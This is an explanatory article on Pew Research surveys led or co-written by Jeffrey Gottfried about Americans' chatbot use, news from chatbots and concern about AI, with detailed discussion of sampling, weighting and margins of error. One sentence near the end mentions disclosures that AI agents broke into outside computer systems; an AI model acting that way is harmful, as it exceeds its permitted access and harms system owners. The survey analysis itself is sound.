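# Jeffrey Gottfried's Pew surveys on ChatGPT and news, and what they show about American opinion on AI

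## Gottfried's part in the surveys and how Pew produces a figure

Jeffrey Gottfried is an associate director of internet and technology research at Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation in Washington, D.C. He has a doctorate in communication from the Annenberg School at the University of Pennsylvania and held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Annenberg Public Policy Center before joining Pew. His Pew biography mentions reports on Americans' digital news habits, their trust in social media as a source of information and their experiences with misinformation. The Family Online Safety Institute's biography, *Jeffrey Gottfried*, adds his later work on AI, social media and the digital lives of teenagers.

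Pew has been asking Americans about artificial intelligence for about five years. It asks how much they have heard about AI, whether they use chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT that answer requests in ordinary language), whether they get news from them, how worried they are about AI and whom they trust to keep it in check. Pew calls itself nonpartisan and takes no policy positions. Its parent organisation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, provides most of its funding.

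### Who wrote what

Gottfried is the first author of *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's main AI report of that year, which he wrote with William Bishop, Monica Anderson, Michelle Faverio, Eugenie Park and Colleen McClain. The report, which Pew published on 17 June, presents a February survey of 5,119 adults.

Gottfried co-wrote the earlier AI reports but was not their lead author. Olivia Sidoti is listed first on the November 2023 piece, *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT*, written with Gottfried, and on Pew Research Center's January 2025 follow-up, *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*, written with Park and Gottfried. The share of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled between the two surveys, from 13% to 26%. For both, the polling company Ipsos found the teenagers, aged 13 to 17, through parents on its own panel rather than through Pew's panel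 of adults. Gottfried is third of five authors on *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, April 2025), which reports a survey of the public alongside a separate survey of specialists.

Several figures that readers might attribute to Gottfried come from his colleagues. The newest figures on chatbots and news are in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), from Pew's journalism team. Pew's politics team produced *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). McClain and Park wrote the 2026 piece on young adults' growing wariness of AI. McClain also led *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), on which Gottfried had no byline.

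A report's byline names only some of the people who produced it. The acknowledgments in *Americans and AI 2026* list eight members of Pew's methodology team, and an outside firm, SSRS, did the interviewing. The authors choose the questions and interpret the answers, but they use a sampling system that Pew runs for surveys on all topics.

### From a postal list to a percentage

That system is the American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults who have agreed to answer Pew's surveys. Pew calls each survey a wave, and the February 2026 survey was Wave 187.

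Pew recruits from a US Postal Service list of home addresses that covers between 90% and 98% of the population. It draws addresses at random and posts a letter to each, with a small payment inside. Only the adult in each household whose birthday comes next takes part, so that the household doesn't just choose whoever is keenest to take surveys. That person answers a recruitment survey, and Pew invites most of those who respond to join the panel. Pew has recruited about once a year since 2014. Until 2018 it did so by dialling random telephone numbers.

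Not every member gets every survey. For Wave 187, Pew selected 5,854 panelists. It included every non-Hispanic Asian member because a proportionate sample would have had too few Asian adults to analyse with much precision. SSRS ran the survey from 17 to 23 February in English and Spanish. Panelists were paid $5 to $15 for answering, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach. Of the 5,854, 584 never logged on or answered the telephone, and another 144 made contact or started but did not finish. Pew's researchers then checked for people who were not really trying, such as those who left many questions blank or always chose the first answer, and removed seven. That left 5,119 respondents, 4,930 online and 189 by telephone.

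Pew weights the answers of these 5,119 people, counting some more than others, so that the sample better represents the country. Each panelist's starting weight reflects their chance of having been recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights to match outside benchmarks, once for the panel and once for those who answered the wave. Most of the benchmarks come from the Census Bureau and cover age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and region. Others cover volunteering, frequency of internet use, religion, party, and turnout and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Pew also trims the most extreme weights so that a few respondents can't swing a result. The adjustment can be small. In Wave 187, Democrats and people who lean Democratic made up 51% of respondents before weighting and 49% after.

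### How much of a figure is chance

A different random draw of panelists would have given slightly different percentages. The margin of sampling error puts a size on this. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, and Pew reports that widest value. With 5,119 people, it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 5,119), or about 1.4 percentage points. Pew reports 1.6 because of weighting, which makes some answers count for more than others, so the result effectively depends on fewer than 5,119 people.

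Suppose a poll interviews 1,000 people and gives half of them a weight of 1.5 and half a weight of 0.5. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 1,250, or 800, so weighting reduces the poll's precision to about that of an unweighted poll of 800 people. Pew's 1.6-point margin of error implies an effective sample size of roughly 3,750 for the 5,119 respondents in Wave 187.

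Smaller groups have wider margins, which matters for every comparison by age.

| Group in Wave 187 | Respondents | Margin if simple random sample | Margin Pew reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,119 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Ages 18–29 | 723 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Ages 30–49 | 1,774 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Ages 50–64 | 1,323 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Ages 65 and over | 1,290 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

To test whether a share has changed between two surveys, one combines their margins by squaring each, adding the squares and taking the square root. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a survey of 3,488 panelists in late June gives a margin of 1.8 points. For a question asked in both February and June, the margin on the change is √(1.6² + 1.8²), about 2.4 points. A move from 40% to 42% could easily be chance, while a move from 40% to 44% probably is not. Simply adding the two margins, a common shortcut, would demand 3.4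 points and miss some real changes. For adults under 30, two surveys with margins of 4.3 points each give a combined margin of 6.1, so a five-point rise in that group may mean nothing. (The formula strictly applies to independent samples. Pew draws both from one panel, and any overlap between them usually makes the true margin on a change a little smaller.)

The share of Pew's respondents who had heard "a lot" about AI was 40% in August 2024, 47% in June 2025 and 48% in February 2026. If all three surveys had margins of error near 1.6 points, a change must exceed about 2.3 points to be distinguishable from chance. By that standard, the seven-point rise from 2024 to 2025 is far too large to be chance, but the one-point rise in 2026 is indistinguishable from no change. Pew also reworded the question in 2026, dropping an opening sentence that explained what AI is, and changed its ChatGPT question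 that year too. Margins of error don't account for changes in wording, so the safer comparison for AI awareness is between 2024 and 2025, when the wording was the same.

### The objection from the 3% response rate

Pew states that 87% of the panelists it selected for Wave 187 answered. It also publishes a much less flattering number, a cumulative response rate of 3%, which counts everyone lost on the way:

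12% × 74% × 40% × 87% ≈ 3%.

Of every 1,000 people Pew tried to recruit, about 120 answered the recruitment survey. About 89 of them would agree to join the panel if all were invited, about 36 would still be active members by February 2026, and 31 would answer the survey. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs a competing panel, insists that the share of panelists who answer a single survey, here about 31 of 36, is a cooperation rate and should never be called a response rate.

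Whether 31 people can represent 1,000 depends on whether the other 969 would have answered differently. Before weighting, the error from nonresponse equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between their answers and those of the people who did. Suppose 50% of responders use a chatbot and 40% of everyone else does. At a 3% response rate, the survey's figure is too high by 0.97 × 10, or 9.7 points. If there is no difference, the error is zero at any response rate. Weighting is meant to close the gap, and it works to the extent that people of the same age, education, party and so on would give similar answers whether or not they take surveys.

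In *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* (2017), Pew methodologists Keeter, Hatley and colleagues compared Pew's telephone polls with government-funded surveys that most of the people selected had answered. Pew's polls then had a response rate of about 9%. On 13 demographic, lifestyle and health questions, the average difference was 2.7 points, compared with 2.8 four years earlier. Estimates of party affiliation came within about 1.5 points of the benchmark on average. Perhaps most tellingly, telephone polls overstated voter registration by a similar amount in 1996, when 37% of people responded, and in 2014, when 9% did. Keeter and colleagues conclude that response rates are an unreliable guide to bias.

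The same study found some very large errors. In the government's survey, 8% of adults said they had worked with neighbours to solve a community problem, compared with 46% in the telephone poll. People who agree to be surveyed are more likely to get involved in their communities, and weighting by age or education does not correct for this. Pew now weights its panel on volunteering, which deals with part of the problem, but it can only correct for traits that it measures and for which it has a trustworthy benchmark. NORC lists several traits that weighting usually misses, including conscientiousness, extraversion and enjoyment of mental tasks, all of which help predict who drops out of a panel.

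A 3% response rate does not by itself make a result worthless, but a narrower objection remains. The 2017 evidence comes from telephone polls with three times the cumulative response rate, and it predates ChatGPT. Pew weights its results by how often people use the internet, which should help with questions about chatbots, but it does not weight by curiosity about new technology. If people who stay on a survey panel for years are also quicker to try a chatbot than otherwise similar people, Pew's estimates of chatbot use will be too high, and the published margin of error of 1.6 points will not reflect that bias.

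### Opt-in polls and answers written by AI

Many online polls are opt-in, meaning that people sign up through an advertisement or a website instead of being drawn from a postal list. They collect rewards for each survey they finish. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, the vice president in charge of its methods, says that such polls can match random ones on a simple question put to all adults, but do worse on young adults and on rare behaviours. Both weaknesses matter for surveys about AI, because young people are the heaviest users of chatbots and still only a minority of people get news from one.

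Much of the trouble comes from people who click through surveys for the money. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Mercer classed only 1% of the written answers as probably written by AI. That figure is a minimum, because subtler AI text could have passed unnoticed. It is also dated, because the interviews took place in November 2024.

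Survey researchers disagree about how much worse AI will make this. The DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) includes the abstract of a paper by Sean Westwood, who built an artificial respondent and argues that a coherent answer is no longer proof that a human gave it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the case and treats separate risks as one. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies, and another used to advise it.

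Kennedy, answering for Pew, argues mostly that cheating on its panel would earn little. Someone with five bot accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at a dollar apiece, could hypothetically make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, cannot sign up for a second, takes fewer than two surveys a month and earns about $11 for each, so a cheat could make at most about $22 a month. That is a good argument against organised fraud, but Kennedy concedes that some genuine panelists could still give the questions to a chatbot to save time.

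## How many Americans use ChatGPT, and how many get news from chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2023, 18% of American adults told Pew they had used it. The figure rose to 23% in February 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. Pew found that use of chatbots of any brand rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues put Google's Gemini second to ChatGPT at 24% of adults, followed by Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%).

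Pew changed the questions in 2026, so both series have a break before their last figure. Pew's chart *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* marks the break with a dotted line, but people tend not to mention it when they quote the numbers.

### What the change of wording does to the trend

Until 2025, Pew first asked everyone how much they had heard about ChatGPT. It then took a random half of the sample and asked those who had heard at least a little, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" Pew counted people who had heard nothing as non-users. In Pew's July 2023 results, 24% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, or 18% of all adults, because 27% had heard nothing of it. The 2025 figure of 34% is a share of all adults, so comparing it with the 24% instead of the 18% understates the growth by more than a third.

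By 2025, the share of Americans who had heard nothing about ChatGPT had fallen to 20%, according to Pew Research Center. Wider awareness did little to raise use. If the share of users among people who knew of ChatGPT had stayed at 24%, only 19% of Americans would have used it by 2025. The actual figure was 34%, because more than four in ten of those who knew of ChatGPT had tried it.

Pew Research Center (2026) dropped the first step from its questionnaire and asked everyone which chatbots they "ever use". All respondents saw ChatGPT. A random half also saw Claude, Copilot and Character.ai, and the other half also saw Gemini, Meta AI and Grok.

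Changing the question from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use" should lower the figure. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would have answered yes to the old question but would probably answer no to the new one. For example, suppose 6% of adults have tried ChatGPT and given it up. The 2026 figure would then have been 50% under the old wording instead of 44%.

Asking everyone can only raise the figure, because people Pew used to count as non-users can now say they use ChatGPT. Some may use it without having recognised the name, and some will choose the wrong answer by mistake. The effect is probably small, since it would explain the whole rise from 34% to 44% only if half of the people who had never heard of ChatGPT in 2025 called themselves users when asked.

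The list of brands could raise or lower the share of people who say they use ChatGPT. Seeing several names may remind people of chatbots they have used, and "which of the following" suggests that the answer isn't "none". But people who call every chatbot "ChatGPT" can now choose Copilot or Gemini instead, if their half of the sample saw that option.

Pew could have measured the combined effect by giving the old wording to a random half of the 2026 sample, but its published results include no such test. The loss of people who tried ChatGPT and stopped is probably the largest of these effects, and it hides growth. Use therefore almost certainly rose between 2025 and 2026, quite possibly by more than ten points. It is unknown whether use rose faster or slower than in the year before, when it rose 11 points.

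The question about chatbots in general changed in the same way, from "have you ever used" for those who had heard of them to "do you ever use" for everyone. The day after the report came out, Guskin and Schreier (2026) wrote in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, for ABC News, that 49% of adults had used chatbots before, up from 33%. But the 49% are people who say they use chatbots now, and the share who have ever tried one is presumably higher.

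### How often, for what, and why not

Many adults who say they ever use chatbots don't use them often. About a quarter of adults use one daily, including 12% who do so several times a day and 4% who do so almost constantly. Another 10% use one several times a week, and the remaining 15%, nearly a third of all users, do so less often. Saying that half the country relies on chatbots would roughly double the actual share, even if every daily user counted as relying on them.

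Americans use chatbots mainly to search for information, which 86% of chatbot users do, or 42% of all adults. Among people with jobs, 38% use chatbots for work. About a quarter of adults use them for fun, and about as many use them to make or edit images and videos. A fifth get medical advice from them, and a fifth get diet or fitness information. One in ten use them for emotional support, and 4% for companionship.

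Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%), but in 2024 men were 11 points ahead. Men are still more likely to use them daily (27% vs. 20%).

Gottfried and colleagues also asked the 51% who don't use chatbots how much each of five possible reasons mattered. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, and distrust of the answers for 45%. Only 29% said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason, and 3% said the same about fear of what others would think. So training would remove the main obstacle for a minority at most. The list didn't include objecting to AI on principle or disliking its effects on jobs or the environment. Some people with those views may be among the 60% who cited lack of interest.

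About two-thirds of non-users say they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, while 5% think it highly likely and 16% somewhat likely. If everyone in those last two groups started and no current user stopped, use would rise from 49% to about 60% of adults. This is a rough estimate of remaining demand, and use could rise further, because people aren't especially good at predicting their own habits.

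### Use by age

Younger adults use chatbots far more than older ones, although people in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with those under 30. The ChatGPT columns below come from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, and the last column is from Gottfried and colleagues.

| Age | ChatGPT, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2024 | ChatGPT, 2025 | ChatGPT, 2026 (new wording) | Any chatbot, 2026 |
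|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% | 23% |
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The last two columns are easy to mix up. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots in general, but the share who use ChatGPT is about five points lower.

The figure for adults under 30 rose three points after 2025, well within the margin of error for that age group, while the figure for those aged 30–49 rose 14 points. The new wording may account for part of the difference. Most adults under 30 had already tried ChatGPT by 2025, so this group had the most people who could have tried it and stopped, and the new question leaves out people who stopped. Older people were the least likely to know about chatbots, so asking everyone would mostly raise their figures.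 Both effects would narrow the gap between young and old even if nobody's behaviour had changed. They are unlikely to explain all of the 14-point rise, but they are a good reason not to conclude that young people have stopped taking up ChatGPT.

ChatGPT use varies about as much by education as by age. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* found that 18% of adults with no more than a high school education had used it, compared with just over half of those with a degree.

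### Teenagers and schoolwork

The table covers only adults. Among the teenagers Ipsos surveyed for Pew, the share who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in autumn 2023 to 26% a year later.

Sidoti and Gottfried also reported the earlier figure in two ways. They wrote in the headline that about one in five teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT (19%) had used it for schoolwork, and in the text that 13% of all teenagers had. The share of teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT grew from 67% to 79% over the following year. If the share of those teenagers using it for schoolwork had stayed at 19%, the overall figure would have risen only to 15%, so most of the doubling came from greater use among teenagers who knew of ChatGPT.

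In autumn 2025, McClain and colleagues found that 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 13% and 26%, which covered only ChatGPT. A pupil who did homework with Gemini and never used ChatGPT would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user in 2025. Ipsos supplied the teenagers for all three surveys, so a change of panel doesn't affect the comparison.

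Some of the 28-point difference must still be growth, and perhaps most of it is, since widening the question from ChatGPT to any chatbot adds only five points among adults in 2026. But teenagers may use more brands of chatbot than adults do, and Pew has published no ChatGPT-only schoolwork figure for 2025 that would show how much of the difference is growth. The 54% also includes many light users. Only 10% of teenagers said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% said some and 23% a little.

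### Three answers to one question about news

Far fewer Americans get news from chatbots than use them. Pew's journalism team, not Gottfried's, asks about this in the most detail, in a survey each August. The first row below is from Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, the second is from Haner, and the third, for comparison, is from *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) by Verasight, another pollster.

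| How often adults get news from chatbots | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2025 | 2% | 7% | 16% | 75% |
| Pew, August 2026 | 3% | 12% | 20% | 65% |
| Verasight, July 2026 | 4% | 15% | 20% | 61% |

In August 2026, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before. Haner reached these figures by adding the "often" and "sometimes" answers together. Pew did not ask people who don't use the internet or who don't say they get news on digital devices, but counts them as "never".

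Suppose someone asks what share of Americans got news from chatbots in 2026. Pew's own figures support three answers:

- 13%, from a yes-or-no item in Gottfried's February survey, where 27% of chatbot users said they ever use chatbots "to get news";
- 15%, from the August survey, counting "often" and "sometimes";
- 35%, from the same August survey, with "rarely" included.

If the February question is taken literally, its figure should match the 35%, since a person who rarely gets news from a chatbot does "ever" get it there. Six months of growth can't explain the 22-point gap, because the share answering at least "rarely" rose only from 25% to 35% between the two August surveys. A steady rise would have put it at about 30% in February, more than double the 13% who said yes.

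The same interpolation for "often" and "sometimes" gives 12% in February, almost exactly what the yes-or-no item found. Most likely, people who would choose "rarely" on a scale say no when the only choices are yes and no. Context may also have contributed, because the news item in February appeared in the same list as "to search for information", and someone who had once asked ChatGPT about a court ruling could easily have counted that as a search. In August, Pew asked specifically how people get news.

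For most purposes 15% is the figure to quote, with the words "at least sometimes", because there is a comparable figure from the year before. The 35% is a fair estimate of how many people ever come across news in a chatbot, but a misleading measure of habit, since more than half of that group chose "rarely".

Other pollsters have found similar results. Verasight found that 19% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, a slightly higher share than Pew's. In May 2026, Gallup asked people how much they rely on AI tools for news and information. 7% answered a great deal or a fair amount, and 57% said they don't use AI for news at all, according to Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

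### Chatbots beside other sources of news

Very few Americans turn to chatbots first for news. In August 2026, 1% of adults named them as their preferred way of getting news. In a December 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked where people typically go first for more information when a big story breaks. The results, published in March 2026, were 36% for their preferred news organisation, 28% for search engines, 19% for social media and 1% for chatbots. PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026) mentions that Pew had only just added chatbots to the list of answers, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

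Search engines reach many more people. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten adults get news from them at least sometimes. Search results now often open with a summary written by AI, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults see these at least sometimes. Many of those summaries will be about things like recipes or opening hours, so the 77% doesn't measure how many people see AI summaries of news. But someone who reads an AI summary of a breaking story in their search results has got news from AI without using a chatbot, so the 15% leaves out some of the AI-written news that Americans read, quite possibly most of it.

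Age matters less for getting news from chatbots than for using them in general. In August 2025, 12% of adults under 50 and 6% of older adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. About one in five teenagers told McClain and colleagues that they get news from chatbots, but that figure comes from a different question and a different panel.

### What people make of the news they get

Pew asks people who get news from chatbots, even rarely, how often they see news there that they think is inaccurate. About half said at least sometimes in 2025, and 57% did in 2026. This group grew from 25% to 35% of adults over that year, so the two figures cover partly different people, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots got worse.

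In 2025, a third of Americans who get news from chatbots said they generally find it difficult to tell what is true from what isn't, while 24% found it easy. The largest share, 42%, weren't sure. This is perhaps the most worrying of the three answers, because these people can't say whether they would notice an error.

In 2025, 59% of users under 30 said they saw inaccuracies at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those 65 and over. Younger users may see more mistakes because they use chatbots more, or they may be quicker to suspect mistakes. Pew's results can't distinguish between these explanations because Pew asked people what they believed they saw and didn't check the chatbots' answers.

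Pew Research Center cites a study by other researchers that checked 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and some kind of problem in 81%. These percentages may well be out of date, because the study used the assistants of 2025 and today's models are considerably stronger. The 45% and the 57% also can't confirm each other, since the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of people.

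### Election information

Pew first looked at elections and ChatGPT in early 2024, when 23% of adults had used it. Pew's *Americans' use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024) reported that about four in ten Americans did not trust election information from ChatGPT. Most respondents had never used it, so the figure reflects its reputation at the time and doesn't show what users think now.

By October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, Van Green could ask about behaviour instead, and 8% of the 5,273 adults surveyed said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives further details from Pew's published results. The 8% amounts to 15% of chatbot users. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, which roughly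 follows the age pattern in chatbot use.

Only 427 respondents were in this group, so percentages within it have a margin of error of 5.7 points. Of these, 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. In addition, 71% had asked a chatbot whether something they had heard or read elsewhere was accurate. That is a striking amount of trust given how many people who get news from chatbots report seeing errors there, although the two surveys covered different people. Four in ten, or about 3% of American adults, asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

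## Concern about AI and how it differs by age

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, a share that has barely changed since 2023. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gottfried's colleagues wrote the two most recent reports on this question, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The full series of results is in Pew Research Center (2026).

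| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 15 points between 2021 and 2026, and 14 of those points came between the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys. Changes in Pew's method can't explain that jump, because the wording was the same in both surveys and everyone answered online. The 2021 question began with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, which Pew dropped in 2022, and Pew added telephone interviews only after June 2024.

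ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks at the time of the December 2022 survey. By July 2023, 18% of adults had used it and most of the others had heard of it. Pew didn't ask people why they had changed their minds, but the timing makes chatbots the obvious explanation. If chatbots were the cause, much of the new concern probably came from what people heard about them, since most adults had never tried ChatGPT.

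The latest rise, from 50% to 52%, is too small to count as a change because the two surveys' margins of error, 1.6 and 1.8 points, combine to 2.4 points. McClain and Park write that Americans have become increasingly worried over the years, which is true of the whole period but not of the last three years.

The question also measures the balance of people's feelings, not how strong they are. Someone who is mildly uneasy about AI-written emails can give the same answer as someone who expects a catastrophe.

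### What people expect, and what worries them

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked adults what effects they expect AI to have. The most common view, held by 40%, is that AI's impact on society over the next 20 years will be negative. Another 31% expect equal amounts of good and harm, 16% expect a positive impact, and 13% aren't sure. People are less pessimistic about their own lives, where 31% expect a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

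Majorities do agree that AI is advancing too quickly (63%, compared with 2% who say too slowly) and expect it to make their personal information less secure (71%, compared with 3% who expect it to be more secure). Since 40% expect AI to do society more harm than good, at least 23% of adults must think it is advancing too quickly without expecting it to do more harm than good. They may object to the speed of AI's development rather than to AI itself.

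Kennedy and colleagues provide the best evidence of what the concern is about. In June 2025, 57% of adults rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, and 25% rated its benefits that way. Pew asked a random half of those who saw high risks to give their main reason in their own words, and sorted the answers into categories. The first column of figures below comes from Pew Research Center (2025), and the second is the first multiplied by 57%, a rough share of all adults.

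| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Of those who saw high risks | Of all adults (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Less accurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Loss of human control over AI | 17% | 10% |
| Use for crime and other bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | 5% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | 3% |

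Most of the people in the top category said AI would make us lazy, dependent or less able to think. The loss-of-control category combines the 9% who wrote about AI taking over with the 8% who wrote about nobody being in control of it. It includes concern about regulation as well as fear of machines escaping their makers. Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties who expected society to be too slow to regulate AI.

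About one adult in ten named loss of control as their main reason for rating AI's risks as high, and about one in twenty named an AI takeover. These figures understate how many people worry about these outcomes at all, because Pew asked only for the main reason and asked only people who had rated the risks as high. For example, about 5% of adults named job loss as their main reason, but 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

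In the same survey, 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This doesn't mean they worry about losing control of AI, since a person might only want a way to switch off a feature on their phone.

Pew finished all of these surveys by 28 June 2026, before that summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. More people might now name loss of control as a concern.

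### Do Americans use AI without trusting it?

The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Gottfried on the public's attitude: "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it". He added that they are skeptical about how it will affect society. The Next Web went further, writing that the gap between use and trust is widening.

"Trust" can mean at least three things here, and a person can have one without the others:

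- **Expecting good effects.** 40% expect AI to harm society. Some of them may think AI works very well, which is exactly why it could replace workers.
- **Believing the answers.** Besides the 45% of non-users who gave distrust of the answers as a major reason, another 30% called it a minor one. People who do use them are often satisfied. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), 95% of those who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, although helpful information isn't always accurate.
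- **Confidence in institutions.** Two-thirds of adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. That is a judgment about the government, and it is compatible with thinking that ChatGPT is reliable.

Pew Research Center has also asked whether AI will ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them. The share saying no fell from 63% in August 2024 to 54% in June 2025, while the share saying yes stayed at 13% and the share saying "not sure" grew. Outright distrust on this measure fell as chatbot use grew, so the claim of a widening gap between use and trust holds for some kinds of trust at most.

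#### How many people are both users and sceptics

Even if half the country uses chatbots and many people expect harm, they could be different people. If *a*% of adults do one thing and *b*% think another, the smallest possible overlap is

*a* + *b* − 100,

or zero if that is negative. For the 49% who use chatbots and the 40% who expect harm to society, the sum is only 89, so there need not be a single person in both groups. The 49% who use chatbots and the 63% who say AI is advancing too quickly must share at least 12% of adults. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect harm to society, so at least 14% do both. (Sampling error applies to these minimums too, and the under-30 figures each have a margin of 4.3 points.)

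The true overlaps are almost certainly larger. For example, if chatbot use were unrelated to expecting harm, about 20% of adults would be in both groups (49% × 40%). Users are probably more optimistic than non-users, which would make the overlap smaller than that. Measuring it properly requires separate results for users and non-users.

Pew has published a few of these. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues compared people by how often they thought they interacted with AI:

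| How often they interact with AI | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a day or more | 42% | 16% |
| Once a day or several times a week | 45% | 13% |
| Less often | 62% | 4% |

People who use AI more are less worried, but even among the most frequent users, the concerned outnumber the excited by more than two to one. About 27% of all adults both interact with AI at least several times a week and are more concerned than excited about it. This supports Gottfried's statement fairly directly, though "interacting with AI" is based on people's own impressions and covers more than chatbots.

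The pattern is similar for health use. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of people who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited. But because 52% of adults in that survey were more concerned and only 9% were more excited, concerned users still outnumber excited users by about two to one (about 11% of all adults compared with about 5%).

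Chatbot users are more pessimistic than non-users on one question, whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 55% of users expect it to, compared with 47% of non-users. Pew's margins of error for the two groups are 2.5 and 2.8 points, which combine to 3.8, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. It may have more to do with education than with chatbot use, because graduates are also much more likely to expect a wider gap.

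Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people expect less harm from it either. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 39% told Gottfried's team that its impact on society would be negative, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive impact (20% vs. 13%), mostly because fewer of them were unsure.

People who use chatbots don't necessarily like them. In the February survey, 61% of users said chatbots help their productivity and only 9% said they hurt it, but just 36% enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount. Pew's figures for chatbot use include people who use Copilot because their employer expects it.

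### Young adults have become as worried as their grandparents

Concern has been flat nationally since 2023, but not within every age group. McClain and Park give these shares for people who are more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
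| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in every survey up to 2025, but the second most concerned in 2026. The share of them who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

The share of young adults who are more concerned than excited about AI probably did rise between 2025 and 2026. It went from 47% to 55%, and that eight-point increase is larger than the combined margin of error of 6.3 points (from 4.2 in 2025 and 4.7 in 2026). The largest change among four age groups will sometimes be a fluke, but concern among young adults had also risen eight points the year before. It is less certain that a majority of them are now more concerned than excited, because 55% minus the 4.7-point margin is barely above half.

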